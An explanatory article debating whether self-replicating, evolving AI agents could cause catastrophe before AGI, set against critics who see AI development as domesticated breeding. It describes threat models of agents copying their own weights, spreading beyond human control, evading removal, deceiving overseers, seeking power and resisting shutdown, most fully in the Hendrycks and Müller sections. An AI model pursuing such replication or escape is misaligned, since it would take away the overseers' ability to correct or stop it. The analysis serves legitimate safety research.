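# Self-replicating, evolving AI as a catastrophic risk before artificial general intelligence

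## What it takes for an AI system to evolve

The concern about self-replicating, evolving AI is that systems which copy themselves, differ from one another and spread at different rates would undergo natural selection, which would make them harmful and hard to control, possibly catastrophically. On this view, it could happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, uses the term evolvable AI (eAI) for AI whose components, learning rules or deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which survival and spread in an open environment determine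 what gets copied. Critics reply that people still do the choosing, that copying would be dangerous with or without evolution, or that ordinary computer security would contain the spread. Part of the disagreement is about what an AI system would have to copy, and what would have to change in the copying.

### What counts as a copy

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, a remote interface that receives requests and returns the model's answers. Others release what are called open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) worked with models ranging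 from under 2 billion to 123 billion weights, and note that a model with 14 billion can run on a personal computer.

A model on its own only produces output. To act, it needs a harness (many papers say "scaffolding"), the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly until a task is finished. The model and harness together make an agent. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, similarly describes a language model joined to persistent memory, tools and a control loop that decides when and in what order the agent acts. One of its examples is OpenClaw, an agent platform launched in late 2025. The harness is mostly ordinary text and code, so a person or an agent can rewrite it in minutes. Changing the model's numerical weights takes further training or some other computation on them.

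Pan and colleagues define self-replication as an AI system creating, on its own, "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality, on a device it can access. The replica has to run and respond to instructions, so files on a disk do not count. It must also keep working if the original stops. Installing some other model does not count as replication either, because a bare model without a harness could not make a further copy.

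By this standard, an agent has not replicated if it copies only its harness and instructions and both copies call a model on a company's servers. Pan and colleagues mostly chose open-weight models because, if OpenAI shut down the server for one of its models, an agent built on that model and all its copies would stop working. Copies that carry their own weights can't all be stopped this way. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore counts obtaining the weights among the abilities an agent would need to replicate in the wild, along with deploying itself on new machines and acquiring money or computing power.

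Copies that share a hosted model could still evolve. If two agents call the same model with different instructions, and each passes its instructions on to its own copies, the two sets of copies inherit different instructions even though the weights stay on the host's servers. The location of the weights determines who can switch the copies off, but not whether they can evolve.

### Variation, heredity and fitness

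The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of what evolution requires. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* (Schoenmakers, Reydon and Kirschning, 2024), a review of attempts to extend evolutionary theory beyond biology, quotes his three principles. First, individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Second, different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differences in fitness). Third, parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness). Lewontin considered these principles general because they assume no particular material or mechanism. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* (Charlat, Ariew and colleagues, 2021) lists computer programs, words and ideas as obvious candidates for natural selection outside living things.

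*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a short response to Müller and colleagues, lists what could provide heredity, variation and differences in fitness in an AI system. Heredity could work through anything that lasts from copy to copy, such as prompts, stored memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model). Variation could come from an agent rewriting its own instructions or building itself a new tool, from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), or from merging (combining the weights of several models). For differences in fitness, Rana and Singh name rewards, benchmark scores, user engagement, market performance, survival and evasion. Selection through benchmarks and markets depends on people choosing one system over another, but selection through survival and evasion does not.

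Plain copying does not supply variation, one of the three conditions, because a computer normally copies a file exactly. Charlat and colleagues point out that reproduction can go on without heritable differences if all individuals are identical. This would be true of a thousand replicas of one open-weight model with the same harness. Some would last longer than others, perhaps because they ran on quieter machines, but their own replicas would inherit no advantage. Variation must also be heritable. An agent may learn something useful during a task, but if it copies itself without its notes, the new copy won't have what it learned.

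Schoenmakers and colleagues describe a reasonable objection to applying Darwin's theory to business firms. Firms may resemble one another, critics say, but they do not reproduce, and they do not share common descent in the way organisms do. The same objection applies to saying that commercial AI models "evolve" from one release to the next, because a company trains the new model and the old one is its parent only figuratively. The objection is much weaker for an agent that copies its own weights and harness to another machine, because the copy literally descends from the original. Schoenmakers and colleagues also report the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that populations can be more or less Darwinian. This view fits AI well, since a group of agents might pass on its prompts faithfully but its memories badly.

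Some philosophers dispute that reproduction is necessary. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, simulated two types of unit that have no parents. The environment produces the units, and a regular extinction event wipes them all out. Only each type's effects on the environment last, and these make the environment more likely to produce more of that type. The type with the stronger effects could still prevail. Charlat and colleagues accept that differences in survival alone can sort a population, but they hold that cumulative change, in which one adaptation builds on another, requires reproduction. A company sorts AI agents in this sense when it keeps some and retires others. Warnings about evolving AI mostly concern cumulative change, in which a lineage of replicas keeps acquiring new inherited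 traits.

### Replication, self-improvement and evolution

Software can replicate or improve itself without evolving, though discussions of AI risk often conflate the three. The computer viruses of the 1980s, for example, copied themselves from machine to machine but did not evolve, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, a history and survey of digital evolution. Steen Rasmussen then added mutation to Core War, a game in which programs fight over a computer's resources, but most mutations produced programs too unstable for experiments. A year later, Thomas Ray ran the first successful experiments with evolving populations of self-copying programs, in a system called Tierra.

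Self-improvement means that a system makes itself, or its successor, more capable. It need not increase the number of systems. An agent that rewrites its own code a hundred times is still one agent, so there is no population for selection to act on. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, an essay that approaches AI from biology, faults the book for mentioning self-replication only under the heading of recursive self-improvement, which "is not replication". The essay argues that computers could succeed humans only if they learned to replicate without human intervention and kept getting better at it.

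AI systems can evolve only if they are copied, they differ in ways their copies inherit, and some succeed more than others. Self-improvement can produce the differences. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) argues that once AI systems design their successors, the traits of later systems will depend partly on how well earlier ones designed and propagated descendants. In its model, the programs determine what descendants they produce, but people control fitness by deciding which systems get computing resources, so the programs evolve under human selection. In artificial-life research, *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) similarly distinguishes programs that reproduce themselves, which can undergo natural selection, from programs that do not, for which the experimenter has to design the selection by hand.

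An evolving AI population would also get its variation from different sources than a biological one. Organisms depend on random mutations and generally do not pass on what they learn through their genes. Evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, according to the announcement of the paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of Szathmáry's institutes. The pace of biological evolution is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI would evolve.

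Nobody in the debate claims that present AI systems evolved their ability to copy themselves. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems replicated and concede that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". They argue that replication opens the way to evolution in the ecosystem scenario.

### A worked example of selection

A small calculation shows what selection does once the conditions hold. Suppose there are 100 self-replicating agents. Ninety-nine belong to a variant that doubles in number every five days, and one belongs to a variant that doubles every four days, perhaps because its harness wastes less time between copies. Both breed true. After t days there are 99 × 2^(t/5) of the slower variant and 2^(t/4) of the faster. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

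faster ÷ slower = (1/99) × 2^(t/4 − t/5) = (1/99) × 2^(t/20).

The ratio of the faster variant to the slower one doubles every 20 days. The variants are equal in number when 2^(t/20) = 99, at t = 20 × log₂ 99, or about 133 days. On day 60 the faster variant makes up only 7 or 8 percent of the population, and on day 100 about a quarter. By day 200 it has passed 90 percent. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes the same outcome in Avida, a research platform for self-copying programs, where the program that replicates faster under the prevailing conditions comes to dominate.

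Fitness here is only the rate at which a variant leaves surviving replicas. The calculation does not include how useful the agents are to anyone or how intelligent they are.

The example assumes that machines never run out and that nobody removes any copies. With unlimited machines, the slower variant alone would have grown about 96 million-fold by day 133, and the two together would number some 19 billion. Limits of some kind would set in much earlier, and if they slowed both variants in proportion, the takeover would slow down too. If defenders delete the same fraction of each variant every day, the total falls but the ratio of faster to slower copies still doubles every 20 days. If they catch the faster variant more often, its advantage shrinks, and an extra loss of roughly 3.4 percent of its copies a day would eliminate that advantage. A variant that starts as a single agent may also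 disappear by chance before it has doubled once.

The calculation also assumes that the faster variant already exists, and shows only how selection spreads it. For evolution to continue, new heritable differences must keep appearing, and whether they would in copies of an AI system is a separate empirical question.

### From von Neumann to the laboratories' risk lists

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what logical organisation would let a machine reproduce itself. He designed one on paper, as a pattern in a grid of cells with 29 possible states each. The pattern contains a coded description of itself, which it reads to build a new machine and then copies into that machine, so a change to the description can pass to descendants. A computer can likewise run model weights and harness files as a program and copy them as data.

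Self-replication entered AI policy much later. In 2017 thousands of researchers and public figures, including Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles. One principle is that systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity must be subject to strict safety and control measures. AI companies then began to test for self-replication. According to Pan and colleagues, by early 2025 OpenAI's preparedness framework listed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk, and Google DeepMind had a threat model of "self-proliferation". Anthropic had a threat model of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which is an agent's ability to gain resources, copy itself and adjust to obstacles without human control.

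These lists treat replication as a capability of a single system, and the evolutionary argument developed alongside them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that competition among corporations and militaries would produce AI agents that deceive and gain power. Rana and Singh argue that current governance frameworks still do not identify the point at which a static or occasionally updated system becomes a population of persistent, modifiable agents. They want regulators to ask of a deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?"

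### What "before AGI" claims

On the view that evolving AI could be dangerous before AGI, the danger depends on reproduction with heritable variation and selection, not on any particular level of intelligence. Viruses meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution and have no intelligence. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on the ethics of evolving machines, similarly argued that physical robots could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence, and that numbers and cooperation might matter more than individual ability, as they do among ants and wasps.

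An AI system still needs some intelligence to evolve. A virus uses the copying machinery of the cell it infects, but an AI agent has to find a machine, move its files there and get them running, which takes some skill. The claim that AI could evolve before AGI requires that agents can gain this skill, and the ability to persist afterwards, before they are competent at nearly all intellectual work. This could be true even if AGI is near, and it leaves open how much damage a population of limited agents could do.

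The philosopher Maarten Boudry, a leading critic of this argument, agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate over AI risk has focused too narrowly on human-level intelligence, a somewhat arbitrary threshold. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he quotes their statement that evolvable AI might pose risks "long before it would evolve to that point". He also agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but he rejects their assessment of how close it is.

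## The argument that evolving AI could do great harm before general intelligence

Müller and colleagues published *Evolvable AI* as a Perspective, a kind of journal article that argues from existing research and reports no new experiments. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Szathmáry has worked on evolution from the origin of life to human language, and Steels is an AI and robotics researcher. Much of their evidence comes from living organisms and from older simulations of evolving programs. Their argument has seven premises:

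1. AI developers are assembling the conditions for evolution.
2. Breeding under human control can turn into evolution in an open ecosystem.
3. In an open ecosystem, selection favours whatever persists and spreads, whether or not people benefit.
4. Doing serious harm does not require intelligence.
5. AI can evolve much faster than organisms do.
6. Any control that is less than perfect selects for variants that escape it.
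7. AI systems and people depend on the same resources.

They conclude that evolving AI could do catastrophic harm before anyone builds AGI. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their suggestion that the point at which AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity may be a more critical milestone than AGI.

### From breeding to an open ecosystem

The claim that developers are assembling the conditions for evolution has the most direct support, because they already breed AI systems on purpose. Genetic algorithms, which vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the best, date from the 1960s. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists newer examples from the paper. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt evolve the instructions given to language models. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short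 programs that rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves whole agents by picking one from an archive, having a language model write a modified version, and testing that version on coding benchmarks. Because the agents write code, the system gets better at coding as it runs.

In all these cases people set the tests that decide which variants reproduce. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps, which are that people still maintain AI systems and that deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution. They also say, according to the same account, that known agents are not capable of full self-replication. Yet one of the replication experiments they cite in their reply to Boudry dates from 2025, before the paper appeared. The paper and the reply are consistent only if "full" self-replication requires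 more than making a working copy. Variation, inheritance and selection have been observed in AI, but almost entirely in systems that people breed.

How breeding would turn into an open ecosystem is more speculative. Müller and colleagues suggest several routes, including decentralisation. Once developers release a model's weights or an agent's template, anyone can copy and modify it cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection also continues after a company has selected for a trait such as docility. A platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention or get past its filters, and attackers will favour versions that attack well.

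Selecting AI for cognitive ability, the trait developers most want, could also weaken human control. Müller and colleagues regard cognitive ability as what lets people control other species, so selecting AI for it would narrow the human advantage on which control depends. Farmers, by contrast, bred cattle for milk and maize for large ears, and neither trait helps the cattle or the maize escape the farmer. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has far outstripped human players without becoming any harder to control.

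Breeders can also misjudge what they have bred. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning based on a system's behaviour, and that such testing can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, suppose a system fails disastrously once in every 100,000 uses. An evaluator who runs it 10,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. If a million people each use it once a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

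Some of these routes lead only to bad breeding, in which people select harmful AI by mistake or on purpose. Open-weight models are easy to copy, so more people can do the selecting, but Boudry objects that this is still breeding. People are out of the process only when a system reproduces without anyone choosing it. The reply describes how this might happen. A deceptive agent gains leverage over people, uses it to expand its abilities, and eventually replicates with heritable variation. Each step is conceivable, but the full sequence is conjecture. It would also be hard to tell when a deployment had moved beyond breeding because, as Rana and Singh point out, there are no measurable thresholds between the two scenarios.

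### What evolution would produce

Müller and colleagues base their claim that an open ecosystem favours persistence and spread on Tierra and Avida, the two platforms for self-copying programs. In Tierra, programs competed for memory and processing time, and Ray programmed no goal for selecting among them. Parasites appeared that saved resources by using their neighbours' instructions to copy themselves. Hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. None of these programs understood what it was doing. "Selfish" in this argument describes a variant that spreads at others' expense, whatever its motives, if any.

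Avida is less clearly an ecosystem in the paper's sense. Its programs live in protected memory spaces, and the experimenters set part of the fitness criterion by rewarding programs for performing logic tasks. Conflict still arose between hosts and parasites that evolved together, and it repeatedly drove the evolution of more complex functions.

These observations show that parasitism and cheating can arise in software without anyone designing them, but applying them to agents built on language models is an inference by analogy. A Tierran program is a short string of instructions that copies itself inside a computer built to run such programs. An AI agent that carries its own weights is many gigabytes and has to find somewhere to run. The logic of selection is the same in both, but the agent might not produce enough copies, with enough useful variation, for parasites or cheats to evolve.

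Müller and colleagues' main example of harm without intelligence is the rabies virus, which infects a mammal's nervous system and changes the animal's behaviour in ways that help the virus spread, for instance through biting. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* makes the general point that an organism can harm or manipulate another without being more intelligent than its victim. The researchers add that people also have exploitable weaknesses, including an appetite for sugar and a sensitivity to THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. They say current language models can already exploit the human desire for affection and attention.

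The biology here is well established, and it refutes the idea that only a superior intelligence could manipulate people. It is much weaker evidence of how soon an AI might do so. The rabies virus has no understanding of mammals. Its effect on them evolved over a long history of infecting them, which a newly escaped AI lineage would lack. However, the lineage would start with a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which no virus has. The more realistic danger may therefore come from agents that use a good deal of intelligence, though less than AGI would require.

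Rabies is also a poor guide to scale, since it kills its victims one at a time and has never threatened humanity as a whole. The argument's example of large-scale harm is cyanobacteria, the microbes whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to the anaerobic organisms that had lived there before. Cyanobacteria did this without intelligence and without attacking anything, but the change took place over geological time. Applying the analogy to AI therefore requires the further claim that AI would evolve quickly.

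### Speed, escape and shared resources

Müller and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI to evolve that fast. It could inherit acquired traits. It could also combine parts of different models and search public code for functions it lacked, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other lineages. Developers already use adapters and model merges, so some of the tools for this exist. How fast a population of agents would evolve with them is conjecture.

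Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years would mean a new one every two and a half seconds. Agents that carry their own weights could hardly copy themselves that quickly. A model with 14 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 28 gigabytes, and transferring it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost four minutes. At that rate, about 11 million generations would fit into 80 years, even if finding a new machine took no time. Agents that share a hosted model and copy only their instructions could go faster. In either case, there would be far more generations than any mammal goes through in that time, though the number of generations does not determine how much useful change each one brings.

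The claim that imperfect control selects for AI that escapes it is an analogy with the thoroughly documented evolution of antibiotic resistance in bacteria and pesticide resistance in pests. It holds only if AI copies differ in how well they evade removal and pass those differences on. The authors' strictest recommendation is based on this claim. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports it as central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

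The last premise, about resources, is needed to show that evolving AI would be a catastrophe rather than a persistent nuisance. According to the same announcement, AI systems and humanity share resources, so an efficient self-replicator "will sooner or later divert resources that are vital to our survival". AI does use electricity and land that people also use. But "sooner or later" is conjecture, because it assumes that the population keeps growing until it takes something people cannot do without. A population of agents would probably run short of computers long before people ran short of food or water. To grow past that point, it would need control over the production of chips and power. People currently do all the maintenance, and a population that still depended on them would damage itself by ruining them.

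Müller and colleagues do not claim that all this is certain. In their reply to Boudry, they appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. This rule is stronger than the Rio principle, which still allows policymakers to consider what a measure would cost and whether it would work. A rule based on the worst outcome could justify almost any restriction that some expert thought necessary.

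Müller and colleagues' comparison with COVID-19 is also about precaution. In the paper, they warn of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Boudry objected that the coronavirus's lineage had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, and that AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues accept the difference but say they meant that scientists already knew every conceivable route by which a new animal disease might reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes before the pandemic. Read this way, the comparison supports early regulation but is not evidence that an outbreak of evolving AI is near.

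### What a major transition would be

The paper's subtitle warns of "a new major transition in evolution". The term comes from a 1995 book by Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith and refers to rare events that changed how evolution works. Some changed the way living things store and transmit information. Early life, for example, used RNA both to carry genetic information and to do much of the cell's chemical work. DNA later took over the storage and proteins took over the chemical work, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains. Other transitions created new kinds of individual. Genes came together in chromosomes, single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and some insects formed colonies that reproduce as colonies. Biologists count only seven or eight major transitions in nearly four billion years.

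According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), each new level consists of a new population of reproducing and evolving entities. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that the transitions they described could easily not have happened, and that there might be no more. The theory therefore does not predict that AI must cause another.

Müller and colleagues still see early signs of one. AI systems are becoming more complex, and developers now pass on changes in new forms, such as adapters and recipes for merging models. Teams of agents are also starting to work as units. If the trend continued, the units of evolution would include software as well as organisms, which they call "Life 2.0". Szathmáry himself warns that AI may "replace or at least dominate humans".

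Open Forum points out that growing complexity and new ways of organising information also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they do not by themselves mark a major transition. For example, a team of five agents that finishes a project and disbands has worked together but has not reproduced. Teams would become a new kind of evolving individual only if they produced further teams that resembled them, and if some kinds of team left more successors than others.

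The seven premises do not depend on the idea of a major transition, which is an interpretation added to the argument. Evolving AI could cause a disaster while remaining an ordinary parasite on human computers, and a major transition need not be a disaster for the organisms that take part in it.

### Humans and AI as a single evolving unit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks AI could bring about a different sort of transition, in which it merges with people. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) distinguishes "fraternal" transitions, in which members of one kind join together, from "egalitarian" ones, in which different kinds do. Animals arose through a fraternal transition, when cells of the same kind joined together. Rainey's model for people and AI is the egalitarian transition that produced the complex cell, when two free-living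 microbes merged.

Such a merger is hard to explain because natural selection can act on pairs only if the pairs themselves vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, and nothing initially makes two separate organisms do so as a pair. Rainey proposes "ecological scaffolding", in which outside conditions impose these properties at first. His group tested the idea by putting mixtures of two strains of bacteria, one red and one green but otherwise identical, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities, founded two new ones from each using samples of about 100 cells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the green strain, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, which looked yellow, the mixtures survived because selection on whole communities outweighed the faster strain's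 advantage within them.

For people and AI, the scaffold would be social. Suppose everyone carries an AI device that affects how many children they have, and each child receives a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Person-AI pairs would then vary and produce new pairs that resembled them, so selection could act on the pair. Rainey argues that the person and the AI would come to depend on each other over time, until the scaffold was no longer needed. This could happen without anyone intending it, but a society could also arrange it deliberately, and Rainey worries about malevolent manipulation.

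The bacterial experiment shows that scaffolding can work, but extending the idea to people is conjecture. Rainey returned to it in 2025 with Michael Hochberg. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists social influence, feedback loops and growing dependence on AI as early signs. The two biologists call the thesis speculative, according to heise online's *Research*.

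Rainey's scenario differs from that of Müller and colleagues mainly in how the AI reproduces. If AI copies itself independently of people, its interests (in the evolutionary sense) can diverge from theirs, and it can spread at their expense. If it is copied only when people have children, it does better when they do. Selection would also be slow, with one generation of pairs every few decades. The danger when AI is copied this way is that people lose their independence. Rainey (2023) points out that mitochondria, the descendants of one of the microbes in the ancient merger, still have their own genome but are essentially subservient to the cell. Nothing in his argument guarantees that people would be the dominant partner.

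### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. In his account, selection works through competition between the companies and governments that use AI, so his argument does not depend on AI replicating in the wild.

He illustrates this with a story. Companies adapt AI agents to their own needs and give them different constraints. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so its owner gains an advantage and competitors copy the design. Companies also hand over more decisions because the agents are cheap and reliable, and they stop checking the results after months without a mistake. Agents that seek power or resist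 being switched off achieve more of their goals, so those traits spread too. Eventually the agents design their own successors, and people no longer have much influence over what AI is like.

Hendrycks argues that humans could finally lose control if such agents "have intelligence that exceeds that of humans". The earlier steps of his argument do not depend on that condition. Companies would still customise their agents and copy what worked, and an agent with weaker constraints could still win business from one with stronger constraints if customers and regulators did not notice. It would only need to be good at its particular job. Oversight of a system with limited ability could also weaken, since people stop checking any machine that seems reliable. Hendrycks's point that a few safe developers are not enough also still applies, because less careful ones could outcompete them.

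The later part of the scenario is much less plausible if the agents are not more intelligent than people. Agents that persuade their overseers never to switch them off, or embed themselves so deeply in power grids and finance that nobody can remove them, have to outmanoeuvre people who are trying to stop them, and keep doing so after the first attempts are discovered. Without that part, the scenario is a market that rewards some harmful traits, which is a serious problem but one that people could still correct. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich argue that the market mostly rewards obedience, so even the early part of the scenario may not happen.

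Müller and colleagues argue that AI could cause a catastrophe by surviving in the open. In their ecosystem scenario, selection can make a population hard to remove even if none of its members can outwit a person. Hendrycks's argument relies instead on superior intelligence. Boudry notes that, unlike Hendrycks, Müller and colleagues do not claim that Darwinian selection is already under way in AI. The two arguments are not fully independent, because Müller and colleagues cite Hendrycks to support their claim that breeding can go wrong, and in their reply they give the agreement between his intuition and theirs as a reason for alarm.

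### The premises that matter most

The conclusion depends most on the claim that breeding can turn into an open ecosystem, where people no longer decide which AI systems reproduce. If people keep that control, the parasites of Tierra and the resistant bacteria have little bearing on AI, and faster evolution would mostly mean faster breeding. The conclusion depends almost as much on the claim that replicating AI would take resources people need to survive. If it didn't, a population of agents could cheat, spread and resist removal for decades, as computer viruses have, and still be only an expensive nuisance.

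Whether the harm would come before AGI depends on how quickly evolving AI could escape human control and become dangerous. If developers are only a few years from AGI, a lineage that needed decades would become dangerous only after AGI existed.

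## The argument that human selection keeps AI development under control

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but deny that this makes selfish or power-hungry AI likely. They argue that selection can make animals obedient as well as selfish, depending on what determines which animals reproduce, and that people still decide which AI systems reproduce.

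Boudry and Friederich leave aside instrumental convergence, a separate reason to expect AI to seek power. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable AI might do both without any evolutionary history. Boudry considers this argument weak and speculative, but it doesn't depend on whether he and Friederich are right about evolution.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

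Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in an abstract "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a feature that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree. The dimensions include how accurately parents' traits are copied, how far an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than on luck, and how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness. A paradigm case of natural selection has plenty of variation, accurate but imperfect copying and a fairly smooth landscape. Most computer viruses are only a marginal case because they copy themselves without mutating.

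AI development differs from typical natural selection in several ways. Animals inherit mostly from their parents, so their lineages branch like a tree. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, so AI lineages also merge, and developers sometimes replace a whole design instead of adjusting it in small steps. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens under these conditions. But the borrowing is weak evidence for that, because bacteria also pass genes between lineages, as they acknowledge, and still evolve by natural selection.

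Their argument relies much more on foresight. People can use it to decide which changes to try, as aircraft designers do when they apply the laws of physics, and then to choose which of the resulting variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice among variants matters more, because it can steer evolution even when the variation is random. Plant breeders, for example, still use radiation to cause random mutations and then keep the plants they want.

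Lewontin's conditions hold whether selection is blind or deliberate, so breeding can be called a form of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich regard this as a question about words. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* takes a similar view of the debate over cultural evolution, arguing that a broad enough definition will make cultural change Darwinian and that what matters is whether the label is useful. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses the broad meaning to show that AI undergoes natural selection, and then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection.

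### Control over reproduction

Boudry and Friederich distinguish the two kinds of selection with a common test of domestication, which counts a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Their main example is dogs. Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet this selection has produced the opposite of selfishness.

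Cats are a less clear case. Most of them choose their own mates, so by this test they are not fully domesticated. *Cranial volume and palate length of cats, Felis spp., under domestication* calls it inaccurate to describe cats as only half domesticated, arguing that people have undoubtedly selected them for docility. If so, people can make a population tamer without controlling every mating, presumably by choosing which animals to feed and keep.

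By the same test, AI is domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce it by making varied copies of itself that competed with other models. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. If an army selects AI systems for how well they kill, it controls their reproduction completely, just as breeders of fighting dogs control their dogs' reproduction. Boudry and Friederich therefore claim only that AI will reflect what its breeders want.

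Biologists disagree about whether domestication requires human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, reject that requirement because 76 to 83 percent of dogs live outside direct human control. They define a domestic population as one that cannot sustain itself outside an environment that people have created. This definition includes house cats and also house sparrows, which people do not breed.

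An AI population could be domestic by this definition and feral by Boudry and Friederich's. Agents that copied themselves across data centres without permission would be out of human control but would still depend on human computers and electricity. Control over reproduction is the more useful test for predicting which traits will spread. Dependence matters more for judging whether the population could outlast the people it harmed.

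The philosophers Boudry and Friederich concede that AI that reproduced without supervision could be gravely dangerous. After many generations of competition, such systems might seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich cannot rule out an accidental release, or a malicious person deliberately setting up a contest for survival. Boudry has since said he finds it plausible that some AI is bound to go feral eventually. He thinks it would be very hard to eradicate, but he expects defenders to contain it, as they have contained computer viruses.

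Domesticated animals that escape can be hard to remove. According to Lord and colleagues, free-living pigs cause an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States and thrive despite intensive culling. But escape need not change a population quickly. *Impact of feralization on evolutionary trajectories in the genomes of feral cat island populations* reports that new adaptation played a minor role in shaping the cats' genomes compared with the relaxation of the domesticated state. An escaped AI lineage would likewise start with traits its developers had chosen, but it might lose them much sooner, because software can go through generations faster than cats can.

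Boudry and Friederich suggest that AI might not evolve blindly even outside human control, because a superintelligent AI would plan its own successors instead of leaving them to natural selection. This does not address worries about control, since people would have lost it either way. The suggestion also has little application before AGI, because a limited agent that could copy itself but not plan its lineage's future would be more exposed to blind selection than a superintelligent one.

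### Boudry's commentary and the replies

The dispute with Müller and colleagues is therefore mainly about how near uncontrolled evolution is. In 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Boudry's commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", and a reply by Müller and colleagues. The commentary condenses Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He answered the reply in a further essay, *What Does AI Want?*

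Müller and colleagues think some current techniques, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are "edging closer" to an open ecosystem. Boudry objects that reproduction with these techniques still depends largely on tests that people set. Müller and colleagues do not dispute this in their reply.

Boudry compares open-weight models to medieval crops and dog breeds, which were domesticated through the separate decisions of thousands of people, often without a plan. He adds that breeders with different aims are less likely to converge on a single type of AI, such as a selfish one. This is reasonable as long as each copy needs a person to choose it. But having many breeders also means more variants, and a single careless breeder could produce one that spreads without help.

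Chess computers are a poor guide to AI agents, though Boudry cites them as evidence that greater cognitive ability does not make AI harder to control. As he and Friederich explain in a joint paper, a chess program lacks what AI researchers call situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how it affects the world. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have it.

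Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, mainly because behavioural tests may miss rare failures. They add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse. Boudry grants that evaluators will probably have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, but answers that breeders selected dogs by visible traits for millennia without knowing anything about genes.

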